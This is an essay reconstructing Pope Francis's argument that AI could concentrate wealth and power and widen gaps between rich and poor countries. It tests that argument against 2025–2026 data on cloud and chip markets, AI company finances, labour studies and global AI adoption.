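# Pope Francis on AI, inequality and the global digital divide

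## The texts and the ideas behind them

Pope Francis led the Catholic Church from 2013 until his death in April 2025. From 2019 on, he spoke and wrote often about artificial intelligence, and much of what he said concerned who would gain from it. He argued that AI could concentrate wealth and power in a few companies and countries, and that it could leave poorer countries further behind richer ones. The second worry overlaps with the digital divide, the gap between people or countries that have and can use digital technology and those that do not or cannot.

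Francis thought AI could speed up research, take over exhausting work and improve farming and schooling. His claims about inequality are mostly conditional, often using words like "could" and "risk", and they make sense as warnings about bad choices rather than as forecasts. He never wrote an encyclical (a pope's formal teaching letter) on AI, so readers have to piece his argument together from speeches and messages for quite different audiences.

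### The texts in order

Nine texts matter most. Eight are Francis's own, and two Vatican departments wrote the other.

- 27 September 2019. In *Audience with participants in the seminar* (2019), Francis spoke to engineers, economists, philosophers and theologians at a Vatican seminar on "The Common Good in the Digital Age". One of the two sponsors was the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development (a dicastery is a department of the Vatican's central administration).
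- 28 February 2020. Francis (2020), in *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly*, addressed the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body concerned with bioethics. Archbishop Paglia, its president, read the text out for him. The guests included the president of the European Parliament and leaders from the technology industry, and that same day signatories put their names to the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of shared principles. Here Francis also took up "algor-ethics", his word for building ethical values into algorithms from the start of their design.
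- 27 March 2023. The Minerva Dialogues bring scientists, business leaders, lawyers and philosophers to Rome each year to meet Church officials and theologians. Francis received them in *Audience with participants in the “Minerva Dialogues” meeting* (2023).
- 8 December 2023. This is the date on Francis's *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (2023), his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. He addressed it to heads of state, religious leaders and civil society as well as Catholics, and in it he called for a binding international treaty on AI.
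- 24 January 2024. Francis (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart*, wrote for the Church's World Day of Social Communications, which fell on 12 May that year. Most of the message concerns journalism and disinformation, though he also asked how developing countries could get access to so costly a technology.
- 14 June 2024. Francis prepared *An exciting and fearsome tool* (2024) for the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, at their summit in southern Italy. He was the first pope to address such a summit, according to the Sunday Examiner's *AI: Pope concerned over ‘technocratic’ future* (2024).
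- 22 June 2024. Eight days later, in *Audience with participants in the International Conference* (2024), Francis summed up the G7 speech for the Centesimus Annus Pro Pontifice Foundation, a Vatican foundation that was holding a conference on generative AI. He asked whether AI was meant to serve people's development or to enrich a few technology giants.
- 28 January 2025. The dicasteries for the Doctrine of the Faith and for Culture and Education issued the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note comparing artificial and human intelligence. They wrote mainly for those who pass on the faith, such as parents, teachers and bishops, and hoped for a wider readership too.
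- 11 February 2025. The Vatican published Francis's *Message of the Holy Father Francis* (2025), a letter to President Macron for the AI Action Summit in Paris. The organisers had invited leaders, experts and entrepreneurs from nearly 100 countries, by the count in the National Catholic Reporter's *Pope: Without human control, AI could show its 'fearsome' side*.

### How much weight each text carries

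Catholics give an encyclical more weight than a speech to visitors. The encyclical behind this argument, *Laudato Si’* (Francis, 2015), predates all nine texts. It is about the environment, but it also sets out the account of technology that Francis later applied to AI. The two World Day messages are the next most useful, because he signed them, addressed them to the world at large and gave his reasoning at length. The addresses to seminars and foundations are shorter, and each was written for a particular occasion.

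Speakers at the G7 had a time limit, and Francis read only part of his five-page speech, the Catholic magazine America (2024) reported, but the full text went into the official record. Any line in the published speech therefore has his endorsement, though the leaders in the room may not have heard it.

Francis approved the Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova* on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication, but he did not write it. The note is easy to mistake for his own writing because it quotes him so heavily. Under the heading "AI and Society", five of the six paragraphs contain his words. However, the sentence on how AI could widen the "digital divide" is the note's own and cites a 2002 Vatican document on the internet in support. Alexander Filipović, a social ethicist at the University of Vienna, described the note as a summary of earlier statements by the pope and Vatican offices. He also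 found that it lacked a political perspective because it leaves global regulation aside. Francis's own messages are the better source for what he wanted governments to do.

Francis sounds more certain in some of those messages than in others, sometimes even when he reuses a sentence. In his 2020 text for the Academy for Life, he wrote in the present tense that "Inequalities expand enormously" and that knowledge and wealth accumulate in a few hands. He used almost the same words in the peace message, with a footnote to the earlier speech, but there he wrote that inequalities "could grow out of proportion" where a certain way of thinking about technology prevails. Between the two, he told the Minerva Dialogues that "evidence to date suggests" digital technologies have already increased inequality, but he named no study. That claim is about the past effects of digital technology in general,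 so it is not evidence of what AI is doing.

### The technocratic paradigm

Francis used the term "technocratic paradigm" for the habit of treating every problem as technical and judging everything by efficiency, control and profit. In the third chapter of *Laudato Si’* he described it first as a stance towards the world, in which a person faces something outside himself, proceeds by logical steps to gain control over it, and comes to see it as shapeless material to which he owes nothing. Francis objected that people had taken a method suited to certain tasks and made it the model for economics, politics and ordinary life. He did not object to science as such, and he praised modern medicine and engineering in the same chapter. He drew on Romano Guardini, a twentieth-century Catholic theologian, whom he quoted again in his 2024 communications message.

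A passage on power connects this rather philosophical complaint to inequality. Francis wrote that nuclear energy, biotechnology, information technology and knowledge of DNA have given humanity tremendous power. More precisely, he wrote, they have given "an impressive dominance over the whole of humanity" to those with the knowledge, and especially the money, to use them. He then asked in whose hands all this power lies, and called it extremely risky for a small part of humanity to hold it.

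Francis argues that people who already have the knowledge and capital to use powerful technologies gain most of the new power from them. Those people work in an economy that, in his account, accepts every technical advance with a view to profit and with little concern for harm. The technology they build then shapes how everyone else lives, in ways that suit its owners' interests. Because success is measured by efficiency, it does not count as a failure when some people lose out.

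Only the last two steps depend on the paradigm. The first is an ordinary claim about costs, and an economist with no interest in Guardini could accept it. The paradigm is hard to test because it is a diagnosis of a culture, and almost any event could illustrate it. Francis's claims about who gains and who loses can be tested against evidence, whether or not the diagnosis is right.

In his AI texts, Francis extended the idea of the technocratic paradigm to the design of AI and to responsibility for its decisions. He told the G7 that AI works on what people can put into numbers, so relying on it heavily might narrow people's view of the world to numbers and fixed categories, and shut out other kinds of truth. In the peace message he warned that makers of AI systems could escape their duty to the community when nobody can see clearly how a system reached a decision. *Antiqua et Nova* defines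 the paradigm more narrowly than he did in 2015, as the belief that technology alone can solve all the world's problems. This definition is easier to state but also easier to disown, since few engineers would say they believe that.

Francis never fully reconciled two of his claims about AI. He told the G7 that AI is "above all else a tool" whose benefits and harms depend on its use. Later in the same speech he said that "no innovation is neutral", because every technology arranges power by letting certain people do things and preventing others. Good users would be enough if AI were a simple tool like a knife, but if its design includes power relations, it matters who owns and builds it, however decent the users are. Francis seems to have meant that AI is an unusual tool, open to good uses but already carrying its makers' purposes. He thought people could redirect technology. In 2015 he gave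 the example of small producers' cooperatives that choose less polluting methods, and at the G7 he said politics should make AI a bulwark against the technocratic paradigm.

### The common good and integral human development

Francis set two older ideas from Catholic teaching against efficiency and profit. One is the common good, meaning the social conditions that let all people and groups reach their fulfilment. *Laudato Si'* takes this definition from the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of Catholic bishops held in the 1960s. These conditions include a working court, a school within walking distance and a reliable power supply, because people need such things to make something of their lives. The common good cannot be measured by adding up everyone's income, and a large gain for one family does not cancel another family's loss of its school.

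Francis argued that social peace needs distributive justice, meaning a fair sharing of goods, and that the state has a duty to defend it. He held that where many people lack basic rights, care for the common good has to begin with the poorest. In 2019 he told the seminar that the common good cannot be separated from the good of each individual.

A related idea, integral human development, means the development of the whole person and of every person, not economic growth alone. Developing the whole person involves education, work, family and spiritual life as well as income. Developing every person means that wealth in the capital city is not enough to make a country developed. In *Laudato Si’* Francis wrote that the market cannot guarantee this kind of development by itself, and he listed questions to ask about any proposed project, including what it will accomplish, for whom, at what cost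 and who will pay. He was writing about dams and mines as much as anything digital, but the questions also apply reasonably well to data centres.

### The test of true progress

Francis's standard for judging AI comes from these ideas and took him eight years to put in its final form. In paragraph 194 of *Laudato Si’* he wrote that development is not progress unless it leaves behind "a better world and an integrally higher quality of life". The sentence does not mention inequality. His examples there of life getting worse amid economic growth were environmental damage, poor food and exhausted resources.

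Francis introduced the theme of inequality in his 2019 seminar address. If technological advancement caused increasingly evident inequalities, he said, "it would not be true and real progress". He added that technology hostile to the common good would lead back to a barbarism in which the strongest make the law. In the peace message he joined the two ideas, citing both earlier texts in a footnote. He wrote that technological developments that fail to improve life for all humanity, and instead aggravate inequalities and conflicts, "can never count as true progress". *Antiqua et Nova* quotes that sentence in paragraph 54, right after stating that nobody may violate human dignity or the common good for the sake of efficiency.

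So the test concerns how benefits are distributed, as well as how large they are. In an example with invented numbers, a village has five earners and a choice of two technologies, A and B.

| Income | Before | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Second | 20 | 18 | 22 |
| Middle | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| Fourth | 40 | 44 | 44 |
| Richest | 100 | 150 | 140 |
| Average | 40 | 50 | 50 |

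Both technologies raise average income by a quarter, so they are equally good by total income alone. A clearly fails Francis's test, however, because the poorest person loses a fifth of a small income while the richest person's income rises by half. The richest villager could cover the others' losses, which total 4, out of a gain of 50, and economists sometimes count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers. Francis's test is whether people's lives actually improve, so the mere possibility of compensation is not enough.

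Francis also would not have accepted that the richest villager simply earned the money. He told the Minerva Dialogues that merit deserves reward, but that people start with unequal wealth, schooling and connections, and that the rich can too easily treat an inherited advantage as a personal achievement.

Technology B is the harder case, and defenders of AI usually have something like it in mind. Everyone gains, but the richest villager, who used to earn ten times as much as the poorest, now earns nearly thirteen times as much. B fails by the 2019 wording because it makes inequality worse. It might pass by the wording of the peace message, in which Francis condemned technologies that widen gaps *instead of* improving life for all. He did not settle the point. A strict reading of the 2019 sentence is also awkward, because it would mean that something that left every villager better off was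 not progress.

Francis's best reason for worrying about B is that he did not think of inequality only in terms of income. At the Minerva Dialogues he also spoke of unequal access to political and social influence. If the richest villager can use the extra 40 to buy the only newspaper or a majority on the council, the other four may have lost influence, which income figures don't measure.

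## Power and wealth in the hands of a few companies

Francis worried that technology companies could turn wealth into influence, as the richest villager might. He never set out the whole argument in one place. Its steps come from his speeches and messages of 2020 to 2024 and from the Vatican's 2025 note, and they fit together roughly like this:

1. Technology arranges power, as Francis told the G7, and it always carries the worldview of the people who developed it.
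2. A few companies hold the data and the leading AI applications. In his 2020 text for the Academy for Life, Francis wrote that "a select few know everything about us while we know nothing about them". In 2024 Francis spoke to the Centesimus Annus foundation of power "already concentrated in the hands of a few technological giants". The Vatican departments behind *Antiqua et Nova* made the same point about mainstream AI applications in paragraph 53.
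3. Nobody can fully oversee the systems. In the same paragraph, the departments argued that no individual can completely oversee such vast datasets. Accountability is therefore unclear, and a company could use AI for its own gain or to steer public opinion in favour of its industry.
4. Good intentions are not enough. In the peace message, Francis wrote that nobody should simply presume that designers will act ethically. AI's effects also depend on the aims and interests of its owners.
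5. Knowledge and wealth could therefore gather in a few hands, as Francis warned in the peace message, with grave risks for democratic societies.

The point about oversight is weaker than the rest. No single person fully oversees a large bank either, yet courts still hold banks responsible for what they do. A thousand small AI companies would also have datasets too big for anyone to read. Complexity matters mainly because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has biased a system in its own favour, which makes existing power harder to check.

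Francis also told the G7 that neither users nor programmers will fully control the good use of advanced AI. This is consistent with a fear that companies control too much, because a company can decide who may use its model, and at what price, without being able to predict everything the model will do.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone, because a few companies could hold powerful systems and still gain little if rivals undercut them or courts restrain them. At the Minerva Dialogues, Francis asked whether national and international institutions can hold technology companies accountable, and he left the question open.

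### Three claims that can come apart

The texts mix three separate worries. The first is that AI companies will gain influence over opinion and politics. The second, in paragraph 64 of *Antiqua et Nova*, is that large AI companies will keep the value AI creates, leaving little for the businesses that use it. The third is that owners will gain while workers lose. Francis warned in the peace message of "disproportionate benefit for the few at the price of the impoverishment of many", and *Antiqua et Nova* quotes this warning in paragraph 68.

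A hypothetical example shows the difference between the two economic claims. An accounting firm charges its clients 100, spends 60 on wages and 30 on other costs, and keeps 10 as profit. It then buys an AI system that does half the work, and lays off half its staff.

| | Before AI | Only one AI seller | Several AI sellers | Several AI sellers and rival accounting firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
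| Other costs | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Fee for the AI | 0 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Firm's profit | 10 | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| Clients pay | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |

If only one company sells the AI, it can charge the accounting firm everything the firm saves by using it, which is the outcome paragraph 64 describes. If several companies sell it, the fee falls and the firm's owners keep most of the savings. If rival accounting firms buy the same system and compete on price, the savings go to their clients.

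The staff lose 30 in every case. Competition between AI companies changes who receives that money, but does not by itself return any of it to the people who lost their jobs. Some of them might find other work, perhaps because clients spend the money they save on other things. The firm might also keep everyone and take on twice as many clients. The Vatican departments allowed for such outcomes. They expected AI to create some new jobs (paragraph 66), and their warning in paragraph 68 concerns AI that replaces workers rather than complementing them.

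### How few companies?

AI companies need chips and data centres to train and run their systems, and many rent them from cloud companies. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates that Amazon had 26% of the world cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined share was 61%, down from 62% a year earlier. These figures cover all cloud computing, so they are only a rough guide to AI.

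US competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market that scores above 1,800 is considered highly concentrated. The five largest cloud companies contribute about 1,325, down from about 1,435 a year earlier, and the rest add less than 100. By this measure the cloud market is moderately concentrated and has become slightly less so, mostly because Google took customers from Amazon. SpaceX and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, entered the top ten for the first time. However, Synergy's chief analyst told Haranas that many newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation.

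The chip market fits Francis's description better. NVIDIA, the main supplier of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending in late October 2026, about double the figure a year earlier. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so it kept roughly $75 of every $100 in sales after the direct cost of its products. Margins this high usually mean customers have no good alternative, although they also give rivals a strong reason to build one.

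A few companies lead in AI models, but they overtake each other. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in July 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 77% of businesses' use of language models. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, fell behind Anthropic in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. The two companies count some sales differently, so the ranking is approximate.

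### A company that loses money while its users gain

OpenAI is a hard case for Francis's concern about wealth in the hands of a few companies, because it is losing money. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue reached $10 billion, but it made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina. The loss was $10.1 billion the quarter before. OpenAI spent about $2.09 in the third quarter for every dollar it took in, and the true figure may be higher, since adjusted results usually leave out costs such as paying staff in shares.

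*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports "aggressive price cuts" by OpenAI. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November, up from 1 billion two months earlier, according to figures collected by the research company Sacra. Many of those users pay nothing. A defender of the industry could fairly say that investors are spending billions on a service for more than a billion people, and that competition is forcing prices down without papal intervention.

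OpenAI's owners can gain even while the company loses money. It was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, The Straits Times reported, so anyone who had bought shares at a lower price held a gain on paper. Employees also share in these gains through stock-based pay, which came to more than $2.3 billion in the first quarter alone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. These gains could vanish. If OpenAI failed, its investors would have paid for a chatbot that other people used, which is close to the opposite of what Francis feared.

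A company might also accept losses in order to outlast its rivals and raise prices later. OpenAI expected operating losses of about three-quarters of its revenue as late as 2028, according to documents described by Fortune (2025). But raising prices is only one way to recover the money. The Decoder put OpenAI's gross margin at 39% in early 2026, up from 33%, so its revenue already more than covered the direct cost of the service. With enough customers, it might become profitable at today's prices. Anthropic was much closer to making a profit, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, according to Dina.

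Much of the money that the model companies lose goes to their suppliers. Fortune named computing as the main reason for OpenAI's projected losses. NVIDIA earned $65.3 billion in net income in its latest quarter, more than twice the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. So in late 2026 the worry in paragraph 64 looks wrong about the model companies but largely right about NVIDIA.

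### Free models and the chips to run them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one of the best known, R1, on 20 January 2025, eight days before the Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*. Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models at low prices, and The Decoder described OpenAI as in a price war with both them and Anthropic.

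These models are a serious objection to the concentration argument. If a business can keep its own copy of a good model, no supplier can cut it off or charge it a monopoly price. It can also run the model on its own machines, so its data doesn't have to go to the "select few" of the 2020 address. NVIDIA's co-founder, Huang (2026), made a similar case in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, arguing that open weights spread leadership in AI across companies, institutions and communities.

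Anyone who downloads a model still needs computing power to run it. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, and an NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre chip of the time, holds 80. A user needs at least nine of these chips just to store the model, and each costs tens of thousands of dollars. Smaller models run on a laptop but can do less. Most businesses that want a large open model will rent the chips, quite possibly from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

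NVIDIA's sales have grown enormously since January 2025, when its shares fell by about 17% in one day because investors expected cheap models to hurt it. When a model costs less to use, people use it more, and every use takes some computing. Open weights seem to have weakened the companies that sell models without reducing NVIDIA's dominance in chips.

NVIDIA has also moved into distribution. In September 2026 it agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, a website where more than 18 million people share open models and data. Huang promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require NVIDIA's chips. The US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). If NVIDIA keeps Huang's promise, the harm may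 be small, but users who chose open models to avoid depending on one company would then depend on NVIDIA's good intentions, and Francis thought good intentions were not enough.

### Influence over opinion and politics

The political claim is the hardest to test. In paragraph 53, the Vatican departments warned of "forms of control as subtle as they are invasive". The phrase comes from Francis's 2020 encyclical *Fratelli Tutti*, where he applied it to economic interests in the digital world generally. In his address to the Academy for Life that year, Francis said algorithms take data from people's digital traces and use it to control their habits for commercial or political ends, often without their knowledge. That fairly describes targeted advertising, though "control" is a strong word for its effect.

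OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and said in August that they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). That is only about 2% of its annual revenue. Still, a company that sells advertising has a reason to learn what its users want and to steer them, and people tell chatbots things they wouldn't type into a search engine. This doesn't prove that OpenAI has tilted its answers for an advertiser or a party, but it gives outsiders good reason to check, and the Vatican departments were right that checking is difficult.

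A huge audience also doesn't guarantee public support. The Straits Times reported that by November 2026 OpenAI had begun a campaign to improve voters' opinion of data centres. The company would have had little need for this campaign if its users already agreed with it.

### Jobs and wages

Francis wrote in the peace message that industrial uses of AI were "rapidly" taking over jobs that only people used to do. That was an overstatement in 2023, and research from 2025 gives his warning mixed support.

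Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in eleven occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found that chatbots had made almost no difference to either. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average, and little of the benefit reached their wages.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found something closer to what Francis feared when they used records from the largest US payroll company to compare workers of different ages in jobs more and less exposed to AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by about 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same jobs had not fallen similarly. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to help someone do them, the distinction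 the Vatican departments drew in paragraph 68. Other changes, including a slump in hiring by technology companies after the pandemic, may account for part of the decline.

Both studies describe an earlier generation of AI. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's growth in 2026 came partly from agents that automate customers' work, and results from the chatbots of 2024 may not apply well to those agents. The studies also leave out most of the concerns that the Vatican departments raised in paragraph 67, where they argued that AI can deskill workers, subject them to automated surveillance and make them keep pace with machines. Workers can suffer all of these harms without any change in salary. Francis asked the Centesimus Annus foundation to assess the effects on employment carefully and to help displaced workers retrain, which suggests he did not think the outcome was settled.

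### Merit and the free-market objection

At the Minerva Dialogues, Francis disputed the view that none of this is wrong because the winners earned their money. He pointed out that people start life on unequal terms. He also objected to treating the poverty of many as their own fault, which he said excuses the rich from doing anything about it.

Francis did not name AI companies, but the point applies to them. NVIDIA's engineers designed better chips than their competitors, which explains much of the company's profit but does not show that someone who inherited NVIDIA shares deserves the dividend. A 23-year-old programmer who can't find a first job in 2025 need not be less talented than one who found work easily in 2021. A defender of markets can reply that shareholders don't need to deserve their gains, since they own the shares and nobody forced the customers to buy. Francis thought ownership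 came with duties. In *Laudato Si'* he repeated the Catholic teaching that God meant the earth's goods for everyone and that private property is subordinate to that purpose.

Free-market Catholic writers had disputed Francis's economics well before he turned to AI. Michael Novak, an American philosopher who died in 2017, suggested that Francis's criticism of capitalism applied better to Argentina, where connections often mattered more than enterprise, than to the United States. Samuel Gregg, long at the Acton Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that *Laudato Si'* gave markets too little credit for reducing poverty. Their argument, applied to AI, would be that large profits attract rivals and that lasting monopolies usually need the state's protection. Heavy regulation might even supply that protection, because NVIDIA or Google can afford lawyers that a start-up can't. These writers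 can also cite John Paul II's 1991 encyclical *Centesimus Annus*, which gave its name to the foundation Francis addressed in 2024 and called the free market the most efficient instrument for using resources and responding to needs.

Their case is strong on prices but weaker on power. OpenAI's price cuts and Amazon's shrinking share of the cloud fit it, and NVIDIA's margins may shrink too. But John Paul II attached conditions to his praise. He wrote in the same encyclical that many people, perhaps most, lacked the means to take part in a modern economy, and that society and the state must control the market so that it meets everyone's basic needs. Cheaper AI gives customers no say in how a company uses its data or political influence. Francis could have conceded that competition was working and still asked the foundation who would control the winning companies.

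## The gap between richer and poorer countries

Most people in the poorest countries have no internet connection, so price competition between AI companies does little for them. Near the start of his G7 speech, Francis told the leaders that AI "could enable a democratization of access to knowledge" but could also bring "a greater injustice between advanced and developing nations".

AI could help people in poorer countries and still widen the gap with richer ones. A farmer's daughter might get a decent AI tutor on her phone while students in Milan get a better one, so that they all learn more but she falls further behind. Francis never classified the ways a country can fall behind, but his texts touch on at least three: many people can't use AI at all, most countries don't make it, and existing AI handles some languages and cultures far better than others.

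### Who can use AI

In his January 2024 message on communications, Francis ended a list of questions by asking how to make AI "accessible also to developing countries". He wrote that the answers would determine whether AI ends up "creating new castes based on access to information" or leads to greater equality, and that people could still choose between the two.

People are born into a caste and can rarely leave it, so the word implies more than a delay. Malawi getting today's tools five years after Norway would resemble caste only if the early users gained an advantage that later ones couldn't make up.

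The older digital divide is still wide. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. ITU (2026) found that a basic mobile data plan in the least developed countries costs 6.1% of average income, three times the recognised target. Only 4% of people in low-income countries live within reach of a 5G network, but text chatbots work without 5G, so the price of data probably matters more than 5G coverage.

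Microsoft estimates how many working-age people use generative AI and groups countries into a richer "Global North" and a poorer "Global South". The figures up to March come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and those for the second quarter come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026).

| Share using AI | Early 2025 | Late 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
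|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer countries | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Poorer countries | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Difference in points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| Ratio | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

Microsoft described AI use in richer countries as growing more than twice as fast as in poorer ones in early 2026. That is true in percentage points, but proportional growth was nearly the same in both groups, at 26% and 24% over the whole period. Poorer countries are roughly keeping their relative place, which is better than the headlines suggest, but they are not catching up.

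Much of the gap predates AI. By Microsoft's figures, 70.1% of people in richer countries have basic digital skills, compared with 48.2% in poorer ones. Among people with those skills, about 39% use AI in richer countries and 32% in poorer ones. If poorer countries had the same level of skills as richer ones and nothing else changed, about 22% of their people would use AI, and the gap in AI use would shrink from 12 points to 5. The calculation is crude because the figures come from different surveys and years.

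Individual countries can also differ widely from the averages. South Africa's share was 23.1% in the first quarter, slightly above Japan's 22.5%, according to IT-Online. In many low-income countries the share is close to 5%, according to the UN Development Programme's report *The Next Great Divergence*. Microsoft bases its estimates on usage data from its own software and adjusts for people who use other devices. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that the results are less reliable for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

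Someone who tries a chatbot once counts the same in these figures as someone who works with one all day. The gap in how much people use AI seems to be larger. In 2025, Anthropic found that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its population would predict and Nigeria 0.2 times as much, a 23-fold difference per person. By March 2026, the top 20 countries accounted for 48% of per-capita use, up from 45% (Anthropic, 2026). Claude is only one product and is popular with programmers, so the gap for AI as a whole is probably smaller.

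Strauss (2026) reanalysed Anthropic's data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and found that income poorly predicts AI use among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives.

### Who makes it

In a passage on quantum computers, Francis told the G7 that ever faster microchips had already become one reason for the dominant use of AI by "those few nations equipped in this regard".

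The evidence mostly supports him. According to UN Geneva (2025), 100 companies, most of them in the United States and China, pay for 40% of the world's private research and development, although that figure covers all research, not only AI. In 2026 the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, found that a narrow boom in chips, servers and similar equipment was keeping world trade figures up. Down To Earth's *AI boom masks deepening cracks in global economy, developing nations most exposed* reports that the boom is centred on the same two countries while economies that depend on commodities stagnate.

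"Those few nations" describes the gap better than "advanced and developing". UNCTAD still classes China as a developing economy, though China holds nearly 70% of the world's AI patents, according to UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025). Italy, which hosted the summit, imports its AI chips, much as Kenya does.

A country can benefit from AI without producing it, just as it can benefit from cars without making them. Production still matters, partly because the profits go to the countries that own the companies and partly because a supplier's government can interfere. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, with exemptions for about 18 close allies. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before the caps took effect. Most of the affected countries had done nothing to provoke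 the rule and had no say in its withdrawal.

### Language, data and culture

In his message to the Paris summit, Francis hoped that every nation could use AI for its development and for "the protection of its local cultures and languages". He also wanted every people to be able to contribute to the data that AI uses. At the G7 he had warned that generative AI treats an idea as more valid the more often the idea appears, and so risks "strengthening a dominant culture's advantage". People then publish what the AI wrote, which makes the common idea even more common.

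AI models' performance gap between English and other widely used languages has shrunk quickly. Microsoft found that GPT-3.5 scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English on a standard test of general knowledge, while GPT-4o scored 9 points lower. On a harder test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. The number of AI users in Japan then grew by about a third in under a year.

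Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that people in countries such as Malawi and Laos use AI less, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Japanese has many rich speakers and a great deal of online text. Smaller languages lack these advantages, and a company has little commercial reason to spend money on Chichewa, Malawi's main language.

One part of Francis's reasoning is out of date. He told the G7 that generative AI "does not develop new analyses or concepts" and only rearranges what it finds. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that had defeated human experts. One was a long-open conjecture in quantum computing theory, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026). Nobody had written that proof before, so no model could have copied it from its training data.

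The cultural worry still holds because it depends on a weaker premise, that AI leans towards what is common in its data when nothing steers it elsewhere. A proof checker can steer it in mathematics, but no such checker exists for a wedding speech. *Which Humans?*, by Mohammad Atari and colleagues (2023), found that GPT models' answers to questions from a worldwide survey of values matched those of a country's people less well the more that country differed culturally from the United States.

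In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals, some with AI suggestions and some without. The suggestions made the Indians write more like the Americans, though newer models may do this less. Francis had objected to this kind of change at the Minerva Dialogues, describing an "imposed uniformity" that leaves people with less to learn from each other.

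### A clinic with a foreign chatbot

Suppose a nurse who runs a rural clinic in Malawi has an American chatbot on her phone. Her patients describe their symptoms in Chichewa, so she has to translate them into English and translate the answer back. Microsoft's statistics count her simply as a user, which makes the access problem look solved. The company that runs the chatbot also decides what she pays, where it stores her patients' details and whether the service will exist next year.

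Each of the three parts of the gap could be fixed without the others. The company could improve its model's Chichewa without giving Malawi any more control. Malawi's health ministry could run an open-weight model on its own machines and still get poor Chichewa.

But they don't cover everything the clinic needs. Even if the chatbot correctly suspects tuberculosis, the nurse still needs a test, drugs and a road to deliver them. Francis's idea of integral human development includes these things, which no AI policy provides.

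*Antiqua et Nova*, issued by Vatican departments, expresses hope that AI will extend good care to isolated people (paragraph 72). It also warns of "medicine for the rich", in which people with money get advanced prevention and personal health advice while others struggle to get basic services (paragraph 76).

A trial in Kenya gives this hope some support. In 2025, Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on an assistant that read clinicians' notes and warned them of likely mistakes. Over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. However, patients did not report significantly better recoveries, and OpenAI was helping to test its own product. Penda's clinics are also urban and keep electronic records, which village clinics may lack.

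### Have digital technologies already increased inequality?

Francis told the Minerva Dialogues that digital technologies had increased inequality, but he cited no study, and neither did the Vatican departments when they quoted him in paragraph 52 of their note. He spoke of inequality "in our world", which could mean inequality within countries or between them, and the evidence for each is quite different.

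Francis has a good case that technology widens inequality within countries, at least for the United States. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2022) compared groups of workers by how much of their work machines and software had taken over since 1980. They attributed between 50% and 70% of the change in the US wage structure to falling relative wages among groups that had done routine work in industries that automated quickly. But France had the same computer technology and a much smaller rise in inequality, so technology can't be the whole explanation.

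For much of the last half-century, however, many lower-income countries gradually narrowed the gap with richer ones, according to UNDP. Computers, mobile phones and the internet spread during those decades. The growth of China and India explains a large part of the narrowing, and both countries might have grown without the internet.

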